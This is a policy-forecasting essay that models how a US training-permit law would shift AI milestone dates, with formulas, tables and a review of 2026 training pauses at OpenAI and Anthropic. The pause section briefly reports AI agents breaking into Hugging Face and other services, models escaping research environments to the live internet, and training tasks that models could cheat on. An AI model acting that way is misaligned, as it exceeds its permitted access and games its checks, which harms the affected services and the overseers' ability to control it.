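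The AI Futures Project's conditional medians have the same problem. Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028 is for an automated coder, which could arrive well before a system that passes Metaculus' robotics test, so the gap of about two years between his date and Metaculus' is not an estimate of political delay.

AI Impacts could ask a random half of its respondents to assume that no government restricts large training runs, and ask the other half the same question without that assumption. Because the groups would be comparable and the definitions identical, the difference between their dates would show how much delay researchers expect from such restrictions. Dropping the survey's current premise for half of the respondents would be less useful, because the difference would also reflect their fears of war, pandemics and economic collapse.

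## How to add a possible permit law to a timeline forecast

A forecaster can add a possible permit law to a forecast that assumes no slowdown by estimating when a permit system might take effect and how long it would delay AI. With the odds estimated earlier for the United States and an average delay of 1.7 years, a possible permit law adds about three weeks to the average date in a forecast centred on mid-2028 and about four months in one centred on 2035. The effect is smaller in the earlier forecast because the milestone would probably arrive before any permit office opened.

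### The formula

Let T0 be the date on which AI would reach the milestone without regulation, R the date on which a permit system is in force, and D the delay it causes if it comes first. The actual date T is then:

T = T0 + D, if R is earlier than T0

T = T0, otherwise

The expected delay, meaning the average over all possible futures, is:

expected delay = P(R before T0) × E[D | R before T0]

If a permit system has a 10 per cent chance of coming first and would then cause an average delay of two years, the expected delay is 0.2 years, or 2.4 months.

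This formula holds however the inputs are related. But forecasters usually have one forecast for the law and another for the technology, and they need two assumptions to combine them into a full distribution. One is that R is independent of T0, so faster AI progress doesn't change the odds of a law in any given year. The other is that D is independent of both dates. The chance of reaching the milestone by a date t is then:

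P(T ≤ t) = sum over all s ≤ t of P(T0 = s) × [P(R ≥ s) + P(R < s) × P(D ≤ t − s)]

Neither assumption is quite true, but they make a useful starting point.

### A milestone around mid-2028 and one around 2035

The earlier US estimate gave a permit law a 3.25 per cent chance of adoption in 2027–2028 and 3 per cent in 2029. Suppose the chance stays at 3 per cent a year after that, and the permit system takes effect a year after the president signs the law. The table applies these odds to two invented forecasts.

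| Milestone date without regulation | Chance that a permit system is in force by then | Early forecast | Late forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | 0% | 25% | – |
| Mid-2028 | 0.8% | 35% | – |
| Mid-2029 | 2.4% | 20% | 10% |
| Mid-2032 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Mid-2035 | 18% | 10% | 30% |
| Mid-2039 | 28% | – | 20% |
| Mid-2045 | 40% | – | 20% |
| **Chance that the permit system comes first** | | **3.6%** | **21%** |

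The early forecast has the same median as Kokotajlo's April forecast for the automated coder. Multiplying each date's probability by the chance of a permit system and adding up the results gives 3.6 per cent for the early forecast and 21 per cent for the late one. Each year of delay from a permit system would therefore add 13 days to the early forecast's average date and two and a half months to the late one's.

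About four fifths of the 3.6 per cent comes from the small chance that the milestone arrives in 2032 or later. So for someone who expects the automated coder soon, a permit law matters mainly if the coder takes longer to arrive than she expects.

The year between signature and entry into force makes a large difference to early milestones. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. If it succeeded, a permit system under a law signed in July 2027 would take effect four months after the milestone. A law that halted large runs on the day of signature, as the Sanders–Casar bill would, has a 2.4 per cent chance of taking effect before mid-2028, compared with 0.8 per cent for a law with the one-year delay.

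However, a permit system that takes effect a month before the milestone would hardly delay it, because the decisive training run would probably be over. If that run starts a year before the milestone, the system has to be in force by the time the run starts. Its chance of affecting the milestone then falls to zero for mid-2028 and from 18 to 16 per cent for mid-2035.

### Why the median can hide a long delay

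A simpler forecast gives the milestone a 30 per cent chance of arriving in 2035, 20 per cent each for 2034 and 2036, 10 per cent each for 2033 and 2037, and 5 per cent each for 2032 and 2038. Its median is mid-2035, and there is a 5 per cent chance of arrival after 2037. The table shows the effect of a permit system whose chance of coming before the milestone is the same whenever the milestone would arrive.

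| Chance that the permit system comes first | Delay it causes | Average date moves by | Median moves by | Chance of arrival after 2037 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 year | 7 days | 6 days | 5.2% |
| 2% | 3 years | 22 days | 12 days | 6.2% |
| 10% | 1 year | 1.2 months | 1.0 month | 6% |
| 10% | 3 years | 3.6 months | 2.1 months | 11% |
| 40% | 1 year | 4.8 months | 4.6 months | 9% |
| 40% | 3 years | 14.4 months | 12.8 months | 29% |

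A 10 per cent chance of a three-year delay moves the median by only about two months, but it more than doubles the chance of arrival after 2037. The possible delay shifts just under 5 percentage points of probability from before mid-2035 to after it. The forecast has about 2.5 points in each month of 2035, so moving the median about two months later offsets that shift.

A longer delay would hardly change this. Even a 10 per cent chance of a permanent ban would move the median by only 2.2 months, although AI would never reach the milestone in a tenth of futures. The median moves further in a flatter forecast, where each month has less probability. Forecasters who want to show the effect of a permit law should therefore publish a late percentile alongside the median, such as the date by which AI has a 90 per cent chance of reaching the milestone.

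### The training pauses of 2026

The best recent evidence on how long a slowdown lasts comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both held back some of their training in 2026.

| Company | Cause | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Flawed training tasks were arriving faster than staff could check them | Changes to the tasks used in reinforcement learning | About a month |
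| OpenAI, summer | Hugging Face attack; signs that a new model could carry out serious cyberattacks | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks; longer for the largest run |
| Anthropic, summer | Models broke into real computer systems during tests | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks; some cyber evaluations | Several weeks; some tasks still on hold at the end of August |
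| OpenAI, September | A research model got limited internet access | Reinforcement learning and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, from November | No incident; a higher safety standard | Pre-training of the next flagship model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for completing tasks, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they had broken into four other services as well. OpenAI had also found early evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. The company used the pause to isolate its research systems from the internet and monitor more of its models' activity, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*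 (2026). Smaller training runs continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

The September pause was shorter but broader. OpenAI tasked teams of AI agents with breaking out of its research environments, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Training resumed on 1 October.

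In April, Anthropic froze changes but did not freeze training. That month, it found problems in more than 10 per cent of its training tasks, including some that a model could cheat on. In the summer it paused riskier tasks until it had built a monitor for them, and by 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

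The November postponement is closest to what a permit would do, because it delays the start of a large run. Anthropic has used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. It will extend the delay if its safeguards are not good enough by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

#### From pauses to a delay

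OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days. They probably delayed a milestone such as the automated coder by less than that, because other research continued, although holding back the largest run may have added to the delay.

The new safeguards also use computation for as long as they run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computation as the model activity it covers. In the earlier example, effective compute grew 12-fold a year. If monitoring added 20 per cent to the computation OpenAI needs for all its work, the company would fall behind by ln(1.2) / ln(12) years, or 27 days. This estimate is high because OpenAI monitors only part of its computation, but it suggests that the safeguards could delay the company about as much as the pauses.

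A pause of a few weeks is weak evidence of how long a permit system would delay AI. OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when they had done enough, while a permit office would need written standards and staff, and could refuse permits. Most of the companies' work also addressed known problems, such as test environments with internet access. If a permit office demanded proof that a future model would behave safely, that would be much harder to provide. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that neither company fully paused and that the campaign group PauseAI wants a far broader and longer pause.

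Competition also kept the pauses short. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that the company didn't know whether its rivals had comparable standards. A permit law would hold back American rivals too, so companies would have less reason to hurry. Voluntary commitments are easy to withdraw. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control it, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

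But a permit could cause less delay than these pauses. If developers could apply while waiting for chips, and the office approved nearly everyone, D might be close to zero.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that pacing AI means giving companies "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not imposing a fixed delay (reported in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). The delay from a permit that depended on such standards would have no fixed length either, so D should be a range.

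### Estimates of longer delays

The figure quoted most often in the debate comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which Anthropic's chief executive writes that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if researchers used it to make AI safer (Amodei, 2026). This is the extra time he wants, not a prediction of how much any law would provide.

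Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is more specific about legislation. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" but asks for a legal speed limit. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei's plan would have companies assess the risks before training and let regulators block training they considered too dangerous. Regulators would have more power than under Anthropic's draft bill, which leaves suspensions to a judge. The plan would amount to a training permit only if companies had to wait for the regulator's approval.

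The speed limit is a waiting period during which a company could not use a new model to improve future ones. Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic will start with 14. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would need six more generations of models to become extremely capable. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, while six of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months, close to Amodei's year or two.

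The actual delay would be shorter, because research would continue with the previous model during each wait. If each new model makes research 50 per cent faster than the last, the older model does in a 90-day wait what the new one would have done in 60 days, so the company loses 30 days. Over six generations, the legal waiting periods would then delay research by four to six months, and Anthropic's voluntary one by about four weeks.

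No published estimate isolates the effect of a training permit, not even Barnett's 3 to 10 years or the 15- and 25-month gaps on Metaculus. The AI delays from the caps and treaties in earlier sections range from under two years to several decades.

Suppose a permit system has a 50 per cent chance of causing a six-month delay, because the office approves most runs after a review. It also has a 35 per cent chance of causing a two-year delay and a 15 per cent chance of causing a five-year delay, the last because the office refuses the largest runs. The average delay is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.15 × 5, or 1.7 years. Multiplying this by the 3.6 per cent chance for the early forecast gives an expected delay of 22 days, and multiplying it by the 21 per cent chance for the late forecast gives 4.3 months.

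### Rapid progress makes a law more likely

The calculation so far assumes that the pace of AI doesn't affect the odds of a law. But alarming progress, and the incidents that more capable systems might cause, would probably make legislators more willing to act. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving agents might be able to take over much of the internet.

If the yearly odds of a law are three times as high in futures where the milestone arrives by 2029, the chance that a permit system comes first rises from 3.6 to about 5 per cent in the early forecast. The increase is modest because the tripled odds are still small, and because an incident in late 2027 would probably lead to a permit system no earlier than 2029.

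Progress also affects the technology more directly than it affects the law. According to The Straits Times, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A speed-up like that brings T0 forward at once, but it changes R only if legislators notice and agree on a response. Amodei wrote that "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

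D may also depend on whether a serious incident occurs. A law that Congress passed in a crisis would probably be stricter than one it negotiated over several years. A forecaster can handle both effects by calculating the forecast twice, once with a serious incident and once without, and weighting each result by the chance of that case.

### Rushed training runs

A permit law could bring some training forward. If the president signed a law in January 2028 that took effect a year later, Larch would have a strong reason to start its next large run by December, because a run that began before the deadline might not need a permit. In the formula, this makes T0 slightly earlier in futures where a law is on the way, and D could be negative for a milestone that arrives soon after the law takes effect.

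How much Larch rushed would depend on how many chips it already had. Legislators could also reduce the incentive to rush by making the law cover training runs already in progress. An investor who expected permit refusals might instead stop paying for new data centres before the law took effect.

### Developers in other countries

Most forecasts estimate when the first developer in any country will reach the milestone, so a US law can delay that date by at most the American developers' lead, as in the earlier example of a cap. Mathur reports that Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind.

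Capping D at one year reduces its average in the illustration from 1.7 years to 0.75. The expected delay falls to 10 days for the early forecast and just under two months for the late one. These figures are too low if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, because their progress would slow too. A forecast of when an *American* company will reach the milestone should use the full delay.

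### Forecasts that already include regulation

The adjustment works only for forecasts that leave regulation out, such as the AI Futures Project's dates since August 2026. Metaculus' dates for general AI already include the chance of a slowdown, at least in principle, so adding a permit law would count it twice. A forecaster who thinks Metaculus users have underestimated the odds of a law should adjust only for the difference between her odds and theirs. For example, if she believes they allow for a 5 per cent chance that a permit system comes before general AI and she puts it at 15 per cent, she should add 10 per cent of the delay to the date.

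The AI Futures Project's dates are also conditional on companies not pausing voluntarily, so they need an allowance for such pauses in addition to the one for permits. But a forecaster who extends a trend measured in late 2026 may have included the effect of that year's pauses without realising it.
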